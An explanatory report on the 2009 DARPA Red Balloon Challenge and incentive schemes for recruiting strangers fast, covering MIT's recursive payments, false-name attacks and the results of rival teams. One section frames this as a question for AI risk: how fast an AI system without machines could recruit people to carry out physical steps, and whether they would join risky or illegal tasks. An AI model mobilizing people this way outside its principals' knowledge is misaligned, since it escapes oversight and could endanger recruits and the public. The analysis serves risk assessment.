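# Rapid mobilization of strangers through incentive-based crowdsourcing

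## What rapid mobilization means and why the balloon hunt matters

On Saturday, 5 December 2009, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, moored ten red balloons, each eight feet across, in public places around the continental United States. It offered $40,000 to the first person or team to report the locations of all ten. A small team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, with the help of several thousand people it had recruited over the previous two days. The event, which DARPA called the Network Challenge, is a standard example of rapid mobilization, in which an organizer gets large numbers of strangers to act on a task within days or hours.

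### Rules and purpose

The balloon hunt was a search contest, a competition to find people or objects hidden over a wide area. Teams usually win such contests by recruiting others to look. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, a retrospective in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the fullest account of the rules. The balloons went up at 10 a.m. Eastern time at publicly accessible sites, where drivers could see them from nearby roads, and DARPA planned to take them down at 5 p.m. local time. An attendant at each site handed out certificates confirming the location. Teams submitted their answers on a DARPA website and learned there which were correct.

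Only registered entrants could submit balloon locations, according to ABC News' *What's With the Red Balloons?*, and the locations had to be accurate to within one mile, according to The Register's *DARPA balloon-hunt compo* (2009). Teams could also trade sightings, and DARPA (2011) noted that the rules tacitly allowed an online market for them.

In case the search took longer than a day, DARPA was ready to raise the balloons again on a second day and accept answers for up to a week. Miles's *DARPA officials launch network challenge competition* reported that Norman Whitaker, the DARPA official who ran the contest, said beforehand that five balloons could win if nobody had found more by then. "We are not interested in the balloons," Whitaker told Miles. The agency wanted to see how people searched for them.

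DARPA's interest was military. The armed forces depend on very expensive surveillance equipment, and DARPA hoped to show that a network of ordinary people, given a suitable incentive, could supplement that equipment and sometimes replace it at much lower cost. Finding ten balloons somewhere in the United States looked like a good test because the usual methods seemed useless. A senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images for the US government, called the problem "impossible", according to DARPA's (2010) report on the project.

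An analyst at a desk could not solve the problem, because there was a continent to search. But anyone walking through the right park could easily spot a large red balloon, since DARPA had chosen places where people would notice one. The hard part was reaching the few people who happened to be in the right ten places and getting them to report to one team rather than to another, or to nobody.

### What a deadline adds to crowdsourcing

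*Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes crowdsourcing as a process in which someone who wants a task done offers a large group of people incentives to contribute to it. The incentive may be money, as on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small paid jobs, or it may be entertainment or recognition. Pickard and several co-authors were on the MIT team that won the balloon hunt.

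Most crowdsourcing is not urgent. For example, volunteers can improve an encyclopedia at any time. Pickard and colleagues single out tasks that need many people immediately, such as search and rescue after a disaster, a hunt for a fugitive, or the response to a sudden health threat. Organizers of these tasks have two further problems to solve.

Rapid mobilization requires word to spread fast, perhaps without mass media, because advertising to everybody costs too much and a disaster may have knocked out the infrastructure. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, amateur radio operators relayed emergency calls. People who hear the message also need a reason to act and a reason to tell others, and an incentive for one can undermine the other. If a team offers $4,000 to whoever finds a balloon, anyone hoping to collect has as much reason to keep quiet as to look, because every new recruit is a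 rival. People living abroad, who will never see a balloon but may have American friends, have no reason to do anything. The MIT team addressed this with a recursive incentive, which pays the finder, then half as much to the person who recruited the finder, and so on up the chain.

### Short chains that usually break

The MIT team's concern with incentives came from research on whether a message can cross a country, or the world, by passing only between people who know each other. In *An Experimental Study of the Small World Problem* (1969), Travers and Milgram recruited 296 volunteers in Nebraska and the Boston area and gave each a folder to move toward a stockbroker who worked in Boston. Anyone who did not know him personally had to mail the folder to an acquaintance more likely to know him. Nobody received payment. Of the 296 starters, 217 sent the folder on, and 64 folders reached him,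 through an average of 5.2 intermediaries.

This is where the popular idea of "six degrees of separation" comes from. The short chains are real, but most of the folders never arrived, even with volunteers.

Dodds, Muhamad and Watts (2003), in *An experimental study of search in global social networks*, repeated the exercise by e-mail on a far larger scale. More than 60,000 people tried to reach one of 18 targets in 13 countries. Only 384 of 24,163 chains (1.6%) succeeded, which Dodds (2021), in the lecture slides *Small-world networks*, attributes to motivation. About 37% of recipients passed the message on at each step, compared with roughly 75% in the earlier experiment. The attrition rate is the share who did not pass it on.

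Small differences in that rate matter a lot because they compound at each step. If a share *p* of recipients forwards the message, the chance that a chain survives *L* steps is *p* to the power *L*. When *p* is 0.75, about 18 chains in 100 survive six steps, compared with about one in 400 when *p* is 0.37.

Dodds and colleagues attributed people's failure to forward the message to a lack of interest or incentive, for two reasons. The attrition rate stayed almost constant after the first step, whereas it should have risen as chains grew longer if they were getting lost. And when the researchers asked people who had not forwarded the message why, fewer than 0.3% said they could not think of a suitable recipient. This second reason is weaker than it looks because the percentage is of everyone the researchers contacted, and people who ignore one e-mail may well ignore the next.

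Kleinfeld argued that message chains may fail because many people have no usable path to one another, rather than because they lack a motive to pass messages on. She had found in Milgram's archives an unpublished study in which only 5% of the letters arrived. Goel, Muhamad and Watts (2009), in *Social Search in “Small-World” Experiments*, tested her objection on 162,328 e-mail chains from two experiments, in which 0.5% and 0.1% of chains reached their targets. They estimated that about half of the chains would have arrived within six or seven steps if nobody had dropped out. But the average would have been much longer, which suggests that some pairs of people cannot reach each other. Lack of motive therefore explains much of the failure, but probably not all of it.

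Kleinfeld's objection matters less for an organizer of a balloon hunt than for the theory. The folder had to reach one particular man, and each holder could send it to only one person. People can tell everyone they know about a balloon hunt, and the news only has to reach someone near a balloon. Attrition is still a problem, as it was in the small-world experiments, because most people who receive a request from an acquaintance don't act on it unless they have a reason to.

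Requests from strangers do worse still. Dodds and colleagues first tried to recruit participants by e-mailing a purchased list of addresses, and under 0.5% responded. But the attempt attracted press coverage around the world, which brought in the volunteers.

### Measuring time and counting people

People usually quote "under nine hours" for the balloon hunt, but that figure covers only the last part of it. Three periods need separate names.

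*Lead time* is the time from the first public notice of a task to its start. DARPA announced the contest on 29 October 2009, 37 days before it began.

*Recruitment time* is the time a coordinator takes to sign people up. According to MIT News, the MIT researchers learned of the contest from an e-mail on Tuesday, 1 December, and opened their website on Thursday evening. That left them about a day and a half to recruit people before the balloons went up on Saturday morning.

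*Execution time* runs from the start of the task to its completion, including the checking of reports. For MIT this was the 8 hours and 52 minutes. (A DARPA web page on the agency's history gives "less than seven hours", but the agency's reports from 2010 and 2011 both have the longer figure.)

The MIT team formed its crowd in a day and a half, but it was recruiting from a public that had already begun to hear about the balloons. For most of November, the contest website drew about 1,000 new visitors a day. After a *New York Times* story on 1 December, traffic rose to as many as 20,000 visits a day, and national radio and television covered the contest that same week. DARPA concluded that mobilization takes "days instead of weeks". That is fair as a statement about recruitment time, but it does not show that an unknown organizer with an unknown task could recruit thousands of helpers from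 nothing in two days.

DARPA found that the time a team had spent mobilizing made no significant difference to how well it did. The five-week run-up may have mattered mainly because it gave newspapers and broadcasters time to notice the contest.

Head counts need the same care, because the published figures for people who only knew about the contest, people who signed up, and people who did something differ by factors of a hundred or more.

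| | Whole contest | MIT team |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | More than 1 million, on some teams' estimates collected by DARPA | Hundreds of thousands of visitors to the team's website, according to MIT News |
| Signed up | 4,367 individuals registered with DARPA | Almost 4,400 according to Pickard and colleagues; almost 5,400 according to DARPA |
| Active | 922 submissions to the website of DARPA | More than 200 reported sightings, according to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* |

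The entries for active people are the least reliable because they are counts of reports. One person can send several reports, and someone who searches all day and sees nothing sends none.

DARPA also gave a total of about 350,000 participants, which later accounts often repeat. The figure is based on the teams' own estimates of their networks, and it counts both people who went out looking and people who only knew of the contest and would have reported a balloon if they had seen one. These passive participants are useful in a search, where a chance sighting is worth as much as a deliberate one, but nobody could send them anywhere or give them a job.

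Other reports have applied figures to the wrong category. MIT News wrote that more than 4,000 teams competed, apparently using the count of registered individuals; DARPA thought that between 50 and 100 serious teams took part. In the e-mail experiment, three quarters of those who registered never sent a first message, so Dodds and colleagues could give the success rate as 1.6% of the chains that began or as 0.4% of the 98,847 assignments of a target to a participant. Goel and colleagues, two of whom had run that experiment, later quoted the 0.4% as a share of the roughly 24,000 chains.

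### The question for a remote coordinator

These results raise the question of what a well-funded remote coordinator could do. The term here means a person, organization or AI system that directs people it never meets, through messages and payments. The MIT team came close to fitting this definition, but it had a name people trusted and an openly harmless purpose, and it was recruiting in its own country.

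DARPA pointed out in its 2010 report that adversaries without satellites could gather intelligence inside the United States by recruiting people through social networks. It proposed a second balloon hunt in a country such as Turkey, with team leaders who had to work from abroad, to learn how outsiders recruit across languages and cultures. It also proposed a hunt with no prize, to separate the effect of money from the appeal of the game. DARPA had no evidence on whether money alone would keep recruitment spreading when the purpose was bad, and could only "hope" that such a request would meet resistance. The MIT team guessed that its scheme would work only where people saw joining as support for something good.

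Rapid mobilization matters to writers on AI risk because an AI system that doesn't control suitable machines would need people to carry out every physical step in a plan, from collecting a parcel to assembling equipment. How much it could do, and how soon, would then depend partly on how quickly it could find willing people and on what they would agree to do.

The balloon hunt is much stronger evidence of how quickly strangers can be recruited than of what they are willing to do. Each person only had to notice something bright and send a message, and DARPA's interviews with competitors suggested that the fun of the game may have drawn people as much as the money did. Carrying something across town takes an afternoon and perhaps a car, and breaking the law for a stranger risks prison. A network that grows to thousands of people in two days when the task is easy may grow much more slowly, or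 not at all, when the task is that demanding or risky.

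## How recursive payments recruit people: the theory

The MIT team based its recursive incentive on dividing the $40,000 it hoped to win into $4,000 for each of the ten balloons. It promised to split each $4,000 between the balloon's finder and the people who had recruited the finder.

### Who gets what

*Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* explains the rule with four imaginary people. Alice joins the team and receives a personal web link. She e-mails it to Bob, who signs up through it and posts his own link on Facebook. Carol signs up through Bob's link and tweets hers. Dave joins through Carol's link, spots a balloon and is the first to report it. If the team wins, Dave earns $2,000 as the finder. Carol earns half of that, $1,000, for recruiting him, Bob earns $500 for recruiting Carol, and Alice earns $250 for recruiting Bob. The remaining $250 of the $4,000 goes to charity.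 The team gets its recruitment tree, the record of who recruited whom, from the personal links, so nobody has to fill in a form.

To state the rule in general, let *v* be the money set aside for one balloon and *r* the number of people in the chain, from the first person to join up to the finder. The person at position *k* receives

v / 2^(r − k + 1)

Dave is fourth in a chain of four, so he gets *v*/2. Alice is first, so she gets *v*/16. Anyone who belongs to several successful chains collects from each. In an example from Pickard and colleagues, a person who starts one chain of three people and another of four gets $500 from the first and $250 from the second.

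The payments for one balloon can never exceed *v*. Adding them up from the finder backwards gives

v/2 + v/4 + … + v/2^r = v × (1 − 1/2^r)

which is always a little less than *v*. The remainder is $2,000 if the finder joined without a recruiter, $250 for a chain of four, and about 12 cents for a chain of 15. The team could therefore make its promise without knowing how long the chains would get. The proof covers only the rewards, however. In the formal model, Pickard and colleagues also include a cost for each person the organizer contacts directly, through advertising for example, and long chains leave almost nothing to cover it.

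The total also stays below twice the finder's reward. A coordinator willing to pay the finder $2,000 can add all the referral payments for less than another $2,000.

Dave's share doesn't depend on how long the chain above him is. He gets $2,000 whether he joins through Carol's link or goes straight to the team's home page, so he has no reason to bypass Carol. Some later schemes lack this property.

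### Compared with a flat reward

Suppose the team had offered the full $4,000 to whoever found the balloon, and 100 people were searching the same area. If one of them was certain to find it and all had the same chance, each could expect $40 on average. Anyone who recruited a friend would then compete with 100 others instead of 99, and their expected reward would fall to $39.60. The loss is small, but they would get nothing in return for recruiting.

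Under the recursive incentive, the finder gets half as much, so each of the 100 people can expect only $20. But someone who recruits a friend has a 1 in 101 chance of earning $2,000 and another 1 in 101 chance of earning $1,000, for an expected payment of $29.70.

A person who looks but recruits nobody can expect twice as much from the flat reward as from the recursive incentive. The recursive incentive is for tasks that too few people know about. If plenty of people already know about a task and the difficulty is getting them to work at it, the flat reward is the better use of $4,000.

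Recursive payments also give a reason to join to people far from any balloon, for whom a flat reward is worth nothing. Somebody in London can earn $1,000 if an American friend finds a balloon and $500 if a friend of that friend does. About a third of the tweets spreading word of the team came from outside the United States, according to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*. That fits the theory, although tweeting takes little effort and people abroad may have done it just because they found the contest amusing.

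### When it pays to recruit everyone

Whether recruiting pays depends on how much each new recruit reduces the recruiter's own chance of finding a balloon. Pickard and colleagues analyze the two extremes of this effect and argue that a strategy that is best at both is also best in between.

At one extreme, each person has the same small chance, ε, of finding a given balloon no matter who else is looking, perhaps because they all search different places. A person who recruits nobody expects to earn ε × $2,000 from that balloon. Each direct recruit adds ε × $1,000, each of the recruit's own recruits adds ε × $500, and so on, so every additional recruit raises the person's expected payment.

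At the other extreme, the crowd is certain to find the balloon and everyone in it has an equal chance, so each newcomer lowers everybody else's. Pickard and colleagues illustrate this with a very small case. Three people have joined, and two of them each know one more person. In terms of the $2,000 finder's reward, the two can expect the following:

| | The other stays quiet | The other recruits |
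|---|---|---|
| Stay quiet | $667 | $500 |
| Recruit | $750 | $600 |

Recruiting pays each person better, whatever the other does. But if both recruit, they get $600 each, less than the $667 each would get if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave all the players worse off, though here the organizer gains from it.

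For larger groups, suppose that everyone else recruits all their friends and one person is deciding whether to do the same. Let *x*₁ be the number of people she would bring in directly, *x*₂ the number they would bring in, and so on. Let *k* be the number who will take part in any case, including herself. She gains by recruiting if

k > (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …) / (x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + …)

A distant recruit lowers her own chance as much as a close one does but earns her less, so the worst case is a single long line of recruits. Even then, the condition holds as long as no recruitment tree contains more than half of the participants. Recruiting all one's friends is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. The largest tree in the MIT contest had 602 of the almost 4,400 participants, well under half.

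The one-half limit applies when people must invite all of their friends or none. If they can choose which friends to invite, the proof needs a stricter limit of a quarter, which the MIT trees also met. For real social networks, the proof needs a further assumption, because the same person may hear from several recruiters. Pickard and colleagues assume that if one recruiter drops out, the others never recruit fewer people as a result. This fails when people join only after hearing from two or more friends. The assumption is easy to accept for a balloon hunt but harder for a strange or risky request, where people may want to see that others have already agreed.

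*Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion using cooperative game theory, the study of how a group should divide what its members produce together. In its model, a group has a value of one if it includes the person with the answer and zero otherwise, and MIT's rule for dividing the reward is among those that give members a reason to invite others.

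A finder must also prefer reporting to MIT over reporting to another team or hunting for the other nine balloons alone. Pickard and colleagues argue that an unprepared individual was unlikely to find nine more, and that anyone who copied the scheme would have started too late. Their argument is stronger against hunting alone than against reporting to a rival team, which could have offered the finder more than $2,000.

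### Fake recruiters

The rule has a known weakness. Before reporting the balloon, Dave could sign up an invented person through Carol's link, then sign up again through the invented person's link and report under that last name. He would collect the finder's reward and the recruiter's reward. This is a false-name attack, which computer scientists also call a Sybil attack. With *m* fake recruiters, Dave collects *v* × (1 − 1/2^(m+1)), and every fake he adds halves what Carol gets:

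| Fake recruiters | Dave collects | Carol collects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $3,000 | $500 |
| 2 | $3,500 | $250 |
| 3 | $3,750 | $125 |

As the number of fakes grows, Dave's total approaches the full $4,000. The MIT team would still pay no more than it had budgeted, but the charity and the real recruiters would lose money. Recruitment would suffer even before any money is paid if Carol expects finders to do this, because she then has little reason to tell anyone about the contest.

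Recruiters can cheat in the same way. *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) describes a participant who invites a fake identity and then recruits real people through it, collecting two rewards whenever one of them succeeds.

Pickard and colleagues found no successful false-name attack in their data. They suggest this was because the contest was too short for people to notice the opportunity, and because the team required a social security number before paying anyone. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is thin because there were only ten balloons and so only ten chains to pay. Requiring a social security number also doesn't stop a finder from signing up a willing brother or spouse as the "recruiter". For longer contests, Pickard and colleagues proposed certified addresses, reputation ratings and even prosecution, all of which require the organizer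 to know who the participants are.

### When recruiters set their own cut

The MIT team fixed everyone's share in advance. In 2005, Kleinberg and Raghavan had studied a harder case in which each intermediary decides how much of the reward to pass on. They called their model a query incentive network, and Pickard and colleagues describe the MIT scheme as a variant of it.

*On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks* (Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, 2007) describes the model in detail. Someone with a question offers each of her friends a reward for the answer. Each person knows the answer with probability 1/*n*, so *n* measures how rare the answer is. A friend who doesn't know can offer part of the reward to his own friends and keep the rest if an answer comes back. Passing an answer back costs each person one unit of money. An intermediary who keeps more of the reward is less likely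 to get an answer.

The reward needed depends on the branching factor *b*, here the average number of further people each person can reach. If *b* is below 1, the chains die out, and no reward is large enough to find a rare answer. If *b* is above 2, the reward needed grows with the logarithm of *n*, as does the number of steps to the nearest answer. If *b* is between 1 and 2, the nearest answer may still be a modest number of steps away, but the reward needed grows as a power of *n*, which is far faster.

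The difference comes from the cut that intermediaries keep. Reaching one level further into the network multiplies the chance of success by about *b*, and an intermediary will pay for that level only if the better odds make up for a smaller cut. The equations of Arcaute and colleagues imply that each extra level raises the necessary reward by roughly one unit plus 1/(*b* − 1) times the previous rise. If *b* is 3, each rise is half the previous one plus one unit, so the rises settle at about two units. If *b* is 1.5, each rise is more than double the one before. When one person in a million knows the answer, this rough calculation gives a reward of a few dozen units if *b* is 3 and something like a billion if *b* is 1.5.

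Kleinberg (2006), in *Social Networks, Incentives, and Search*, concluded that searching a network with too few connections may require an enormous investment. Arcaute and colleagues showed that the threshold at 2 holds however the number of contacts varies from person to person, as long as that number has an upper limit. They also showed that the threshold disappears if the questioner insists on near-certainty, with a chance of failure of at most 1/*n*. The reward then has to grow as a power of *n* even in a well-connected network.

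The average MIT participant in the balloon hunt recruited 0.93 others, which is below even the first threshold. These thresholds don't apply directly to the hunt, though, because the model has only one starting point and the team had hundreds of separate ones.

In 2012 Cebrian, who had been on the MIT team, and several co-authors analyzed a rule closer to the team's own, called a split contract. As *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) summarizes it, the questioner pays the person with the answer a set reward, and each recruiter on the path receives a fraction of what the next person down receives. Intermediaries still act in their own interest, but the threshold at a branching factor of 2 disappears, and for any branching factor above 1 there is an equilibrium in which the cost grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Being nearly certain of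 getting the answer is still expensive. Split contracts are also open to false-name attacks, as the MIT rule was, while Kleinberg and Raghavan's fixed offers resist them.

### Making fake names unprofitable

One defense against fake identities is to charge people to join. In multi-level marketing, where customers earn fees for bringing in other customers, everyone who joins has to buy the product. Emek and co-authors (2011) and Drucker and Fleischer (2012) studied reward rules for this setting. As Chen and colleagues explain, each fake customer costs the purchase price, and these rules limit referral fees so that creating fakes isn't profitable. The limits reduce what recruiters earn, and they work only if joining costs money. Joining the MIT team was free, and a fee would presumably have put off many of the people the team wanted.

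Chen and colleagues propose a different defense, which they call a direct referral mechanism. Most of the money goes to the person with the answer and that person's immediate recruiter. Everyone further up the chain gets only enough to cover the cost of passing the answer along. However many fake names a person invents, at most one of them can be the immediate recruiter. The recruiter's reward also falls as the chain gets longer, and when several people have the answer, the organizer picks the one closest to the start. Adding a fake name lengthens the chain, which lowers the reward and may lead the organizer to pick someone else. If the branching factor is above 1 and the answer is sufficiently rare, the expected cost of searching *h* levels deep grows only with the square of *h*.

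Chen and colleagues say that this protection fails if participants already know how the search will turn out, and a person standing beside a balloon knows much more than someone who has just heard of the contest. Choosing the answer closest to the start is also awkward in a race, because the organizer wants to accept the first correct report.

Babaioff and colleagues studied the problem in Bitcoin. Computers in the network compete to authorize each transaction and collect a fee, so, as with a flat reward, a computer that learns of a transaction does best by not passing it on. In the researchers' model, the organizer first informs a number of people, called seeds. Each seed is at the top of a tree in which everyone can tell the same number of others, at least three. Everyone who hears has an equal chance of winning a prize of one unit. People can see how many names are above them in the chain,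 and they can add fake names.

The basic scheme sets a maximum chain length *H* and a bonus β. Each recruiter in the winning chain gets β. The winner gets the prize, plus β for her own place and for every unused place after it. If the chain is longer than *H*, nobody gets anything. Suppose that *H* is 5, β is one unit, and the winner is third in the chain. She gets the prize plus three units, and her two recruiters get one unit each. Two fake names would only have filled the two unused places, and she would have received the same amount. Adding fake names before passing the message on doesn't help either, because they use up places in the chain and cut off the bottom layer of the tree, which has the most people.

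Babaioff and colleagues prove that passing the message on under one's own name survives when players repeatedly eliminate their inferior choices, and that it is the only strategy left under at least one order of elimination. Combining two versions of the scheme reduces the requirements to 15 seeds and an expected total payment of at most three units. The MIT rule always pays out less than two finder's rewards in total, so the protection seems to add little cost.

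The assumptions are a bigger problem than the price. The analysis assumes regular trees in which each person is the only source of news for everyone below. Real networks are different, and Babaioff and colleagues leave them as an open question. The analysis also assumes that people reason through many rounds of what others would rule out, which ordinary people are unlikely to do. A rule under which honest recruiting is best whatever anyone else does would be better, but Babaioff and colleagues prove that none exists in their setting once the trees are at least three levels deep.

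*Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* (2020) does find rules of this stronger kind, for query networks. The two results are compatible because the settings differ. In a query network, a person either has the answer or doesn't, so those without it lose nothing by asking their friends. In the Bitcoin model, everyone who hears the news becomes a competitor. A balloon hunt falls between the two. Recruits may be rivals before anyone has seen a balloon, but a person who has found one no longer needs to recruit.

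### What protection costs the finder

In *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, Tang and Zhang (2023) also consider the opposite kind of cheating, in which several people pose as one. They prove that no rule can prevent both kinds while paying everyone on the winning chain.

If a person never earns more by splitting into two names, then one name must earn at least as much as two neighboring names in a chain that is one longer. Applying this rule to each of those two names shows that one name must earn at least as much as three neighboring names in a chain that is two longer, with the middle name's payment counted twice. But if three people never gain by posing as one, a single name can earn no more than those three names' payments counted once each. Both limits can hold only if the middle person gets nothing.

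The MIT rule prevents the second kind of cheating but allows the first. People who merge into one name never gain, because they give up at least one payment.

Tang and Zhang also prove that if a rule prevents false names and pays everyone on the chain, the finder's reward has to fall as the chain gets longer. Their own family of rules shows by how much. Suppose recruiters still get half of what the next person gets, and a finder without a recruiter gets the whole $4,000. To make fake names unprofitable, each extra person in the chain must then cut the finder's reward by at least a third:

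| People in the chain | Finder's reward, MIT rule | Highest finder's reward that resists false names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $2,667 |
| 3 | $2,000 | $1,778 |
| 4 | $2,000 | $1,185 |

In the chain of four, Dave would get $1,185, Carol $593, Bob $296 and Alice $148, all less than the MIT team promised them. Dave would also have a new reason to cheat Carol, because he could collect $4,000 by ignoring her link and signing up on the home page. Tang and Zhang's model rules this out by assuming that people can join only through whoever told them, but an open website can't enforce that. Paying recruiters a tenth instead of a half would shrink the required cut to about 9% per person, but Carol would then have much less reason to recruit.

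The MIT team's decision to accept the weakness seems sensible for a contest lasting a few days, with few payments and an identity check before each one. A coordinator that pays strangers anonymously for months would be more vulnerable, because people would have time to learn how to exploit the weakness and no identity checks would stop them.

### What the models leave out

All of these results depend on people believing they will be paid. The MIT team could pay only if it won. If people think they have a one in ten chance of being paid, every expected reward falls to a tenth, but recruiting is still better than not recruiting as long as it has no downside. If it takes an hour of work or annoys a friend, say, the smaller expected reward may not be enough. An unknown coordinator therefore has to offer more than a trusted one for the same effort, or pay something in advance.

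The analysis by Pickard and colleagues also leaves out effort. It assumes that a person's chance of finding a balloon doesn't depend on how hard they look, and that telling friends takes no effort. This omission probably matters, because the expected payments were small. Even if the MIT team had been certain to win and had paid all $40,000 to its almost 4,400 members, they would have received about $9 each on average. That might justify forwarding a link, but hardly a day of driving around. People who did more than forward a link were probably enjoying themselves, or were drawn by the slim chance of a large prize. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) describes eight systems that get people to do work for computers, and only one of them, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, relies mainly on money. The others offer incentives such as fun, reputation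 or access to a website.

The formulas also leave out trust between friends, although it was part of the original motivation. Arcaute and colleagues begin from the idea that an answer is more reliable when it arrives through a chain of people who know each other. A recruiter's friends trust the organizer partly because they trust the recruiter, who can lose that trust if the promise turns out to be false. The models mostly assume that answers are true, but a real organizer has to spend time and money checking them.

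None of the models includes a penalty for taking part. If the task is illegal, a recruit might earn the recruiter $1,000 or might go to the police, and no referral payment makes up for a serious chance of prison. The payment rule adds to this risk because the coordinator needs a record of who recruited whom to pay recruiters. Checking identities to prevent false names would put real names in that record, which gives people good reason not to join an illegal task.

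## What happened in the Red Balloon Challenge

The MIT team was one of between 50 and 100 serious competitors in the balloon hunt, often called the Red Balloon Challenge. Some teams offered money, one appealed for charity, and one man sent his Twitter followers a message. The results allow a rough comparison of these methods, although nobody designed the contest as an experiment.

By DARPA's count, 58 teams found at least two balloons and 19 found more than five. These ten teams cover the range of approaches:

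| Team | How it got help | When it started | Balloons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Payments to finders and their recruiters | A day and a half before the hunt | 10 |
| Georgia Tech | Appeal on behalf of the American Red Cross | Three weeks before | 9 |
| George Hotz | Message to his Twitter followers, and trades | An hour before | 8 |
| Groundspeak | E-mails to its members | Two days before | 7 |
| Nerdfighters | Video for existing fans | A day before | 7 |
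| DeciNena | Comments on blogs | Not stated | 7 |
| iSchools | University mailing lists, and searches of public posts | Two weeks before | 6 |
| iNeighbors | Existing neighborhood-watch network | No recruiting | 5 |
| Spot Big Red | Videos, and payments for reports | Soon after DARPA's announcement | 1 |
| Harvard Business School | Alumni e-mails, tweets and a news story | Not stated | 0 |

### Teams that built a crowd from nothing

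The MIT network grew from four people who had no existing audience. They opened their website on Thursday evening, offering to share the prize among finders and recruiters, and had all ten locations just before 7 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday.

The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) team came second with nine balloons, having promised any winnings to the American Red Cross. Ethan Trewhitt, an engineer on the team, wrote in a blog post for Communications of the ACM that paying only the people who happened to see a balloon seemed unfair to loyal helpers who saw none, and that a donation would avoid the paperwork of splitting the prize. His colleague Erica Briscoe also expected a charity appeal to spread more widely than an offer of money, according to Scientific American's *Inflated Expectations*.

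The team's network didn't spread very far, eventually reaching about 1,400 people. The team invited friends on Facebook, gave an interview to National Public Radio and worked to get its website near the top of Google's results. Before the hunt, about 3,000 people visited the site and 850 joined the Facebook group. The team also asked a large shipping company whether its drivers could look out for balloons, but the company declined because it was worried about their safety.

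On the day, seven GTRI employees ran the search from a laboratory. They telephoned businesses near reported sightings and asked staff to step outside and look. Two of them drove to a park in Atlanta and found a balloon there. Trewhitt wrote in a second post for Communications of the ACM that the team had high confidence in only seven locations when the balloons came down. Nine of its answers were right. The team had no record of anyone reporting the tenth balloon, in Katy, Texas.

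The MIT team signed up about three times as many people in a day and a half as GTRI did in three weeks, but it found only one more balloon. A gap that small could easily be due to luck. If a team has a 90% chance of hearing about each balloon, independently of the others, it will find all ten about 35% of the time and exactly nine about 39%.

Spot Big Red is the clearest case of a team that offered money but failed to draw a crowd. It launched its website soon after DARPA announced the contest, released short videos with a catchy song, promised payments for reports and confirmations, and bought advertising on Google searches for the word "challenge". DARPA considered the plan fairly well designed, but no news organization covered the team, few people joined, and the team reported only one balloon. DARPA mentioned no payment for recruiters, so the team's failure is weak evidence against recursive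 incentives in particular.

Red Balloon Race resembled the winning MIT team more closely. Two recent MIT graduates started it in the final week and offered money for reporting a balloon, confirming a report, or referring a successful spotter. They gave people a tool for inviting all their Facebook friends at once. Like the winners, they could use the MIT name, but they got much less press coverage. The two graduates appear to be Chris Rodriguez and Tara Chang of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who took third place with eight balloons.

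### Teams that already had an audience

George Hotz, a hacker who had become famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, heard about the contest the day before it began. He announced his entry on Twitter an hour before the balloons went up. DARPA reported that he had almost 50,000 followers, while Pickard and colleagues reported more than 35,000. His followers found four balloons, and he got the locations of four more by trading with rival teams.

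The Nerdfighters were fans of a video blog called Brotherhood 2.0, with about 5,000 active followers. The video announcing their team drew more than 90,000 views in less than 24 hours. About 2,000 people looked for balloons, and another 3,000 monitored other teams' messages or spread false sightings. The organizers collected mobile numbers and addresses for over 2,000 people they trusted. Ten coordinators talking over Skype could text whoever was near a reported balloon and ask them to check it.

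The count of 2,000 searchers is more useful than most figures from the contest because it includes only people who acted. There was one searcher for every 45 views of the video, even though the audience was young, enthusiastic and already organized.

Groundspeak had an even larger audience. The company coordinates geocaching, a hobby in which people use satellite navigation to find hidden objects, and it had hundreds of thousands of paying members. It e-mailed them two days before the hunt and again the day before. Its database also held members' locations, so it could easily find someone to verify a report. The geocachers found seven balloons.

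A large audience did not guarantee success. A Harvard Business School graduate tried to mobilize the school's alumni through e-mail lists and Twitter, and ABCNews.com ran a story featuring the team. The team's leader claimed almost two million "impressions", a count of how many times a message is shown, so someone who saw the e-mail, a tweet and the news story would count three times. The team reported no balloons. Its leader told DARPA afterwards that the team had put too much effort into marketing and too little thought into the search.

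The iSchools team, from five American universities, wrote to students, staff and alumni across the country. Only a handful of the observers who registered in advance did anything on the day, and they found one balloon. The team's analysts found five more by studying Twitter and the websites of rival teams.

### Balloons that needed no recruits

Anyone could have done what the iSchools analysts did. According to DARPA, five of the ten correct locations were available on Twitter alone by the end of the day. A team with no recruits could therefore have found half the balloons, if it could tell true sightings from false ones, and then traded for more.

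A team's total is a poor measure of how well it mobilized people, because teams could also find balloons by searching the Internet. Hotz's followers supplied four balloons, fewer than a careful reader of Twitter could have collected. Spot Big Red found only one, partly because it had not planned to search the Internet on the day.

The iNeighbors team's result shows more cleanly what a network can do without adding members. The team's members already belonged to a website for neighborhood watch groups and community organizing. The organizers did no marketing, recruiting or trading, because they wanted to see how well existing members would report something in their own neighborhoods. The members reported five of the ten balloons.

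### How many people joined the MIT team

Published counts of MIT's recruits range from about 4,400 to about 5,400. Pickard and colleagues report almost 4,400 in the roughly 36 hours before the hunt. Campus Technology's *MIT Takes Prize for Balloon-Based Experiment in Social Networking* (2009) and MIT News both give 5,000 by Saturday. Discover's *MIT Team Uses 4,600 Informants to Win DARPA Scavenger Hunt* gives more than 4,600. DARPA's 2010 report gives "almost 5,400" in one place and a network "exceeding 5,000" in another.

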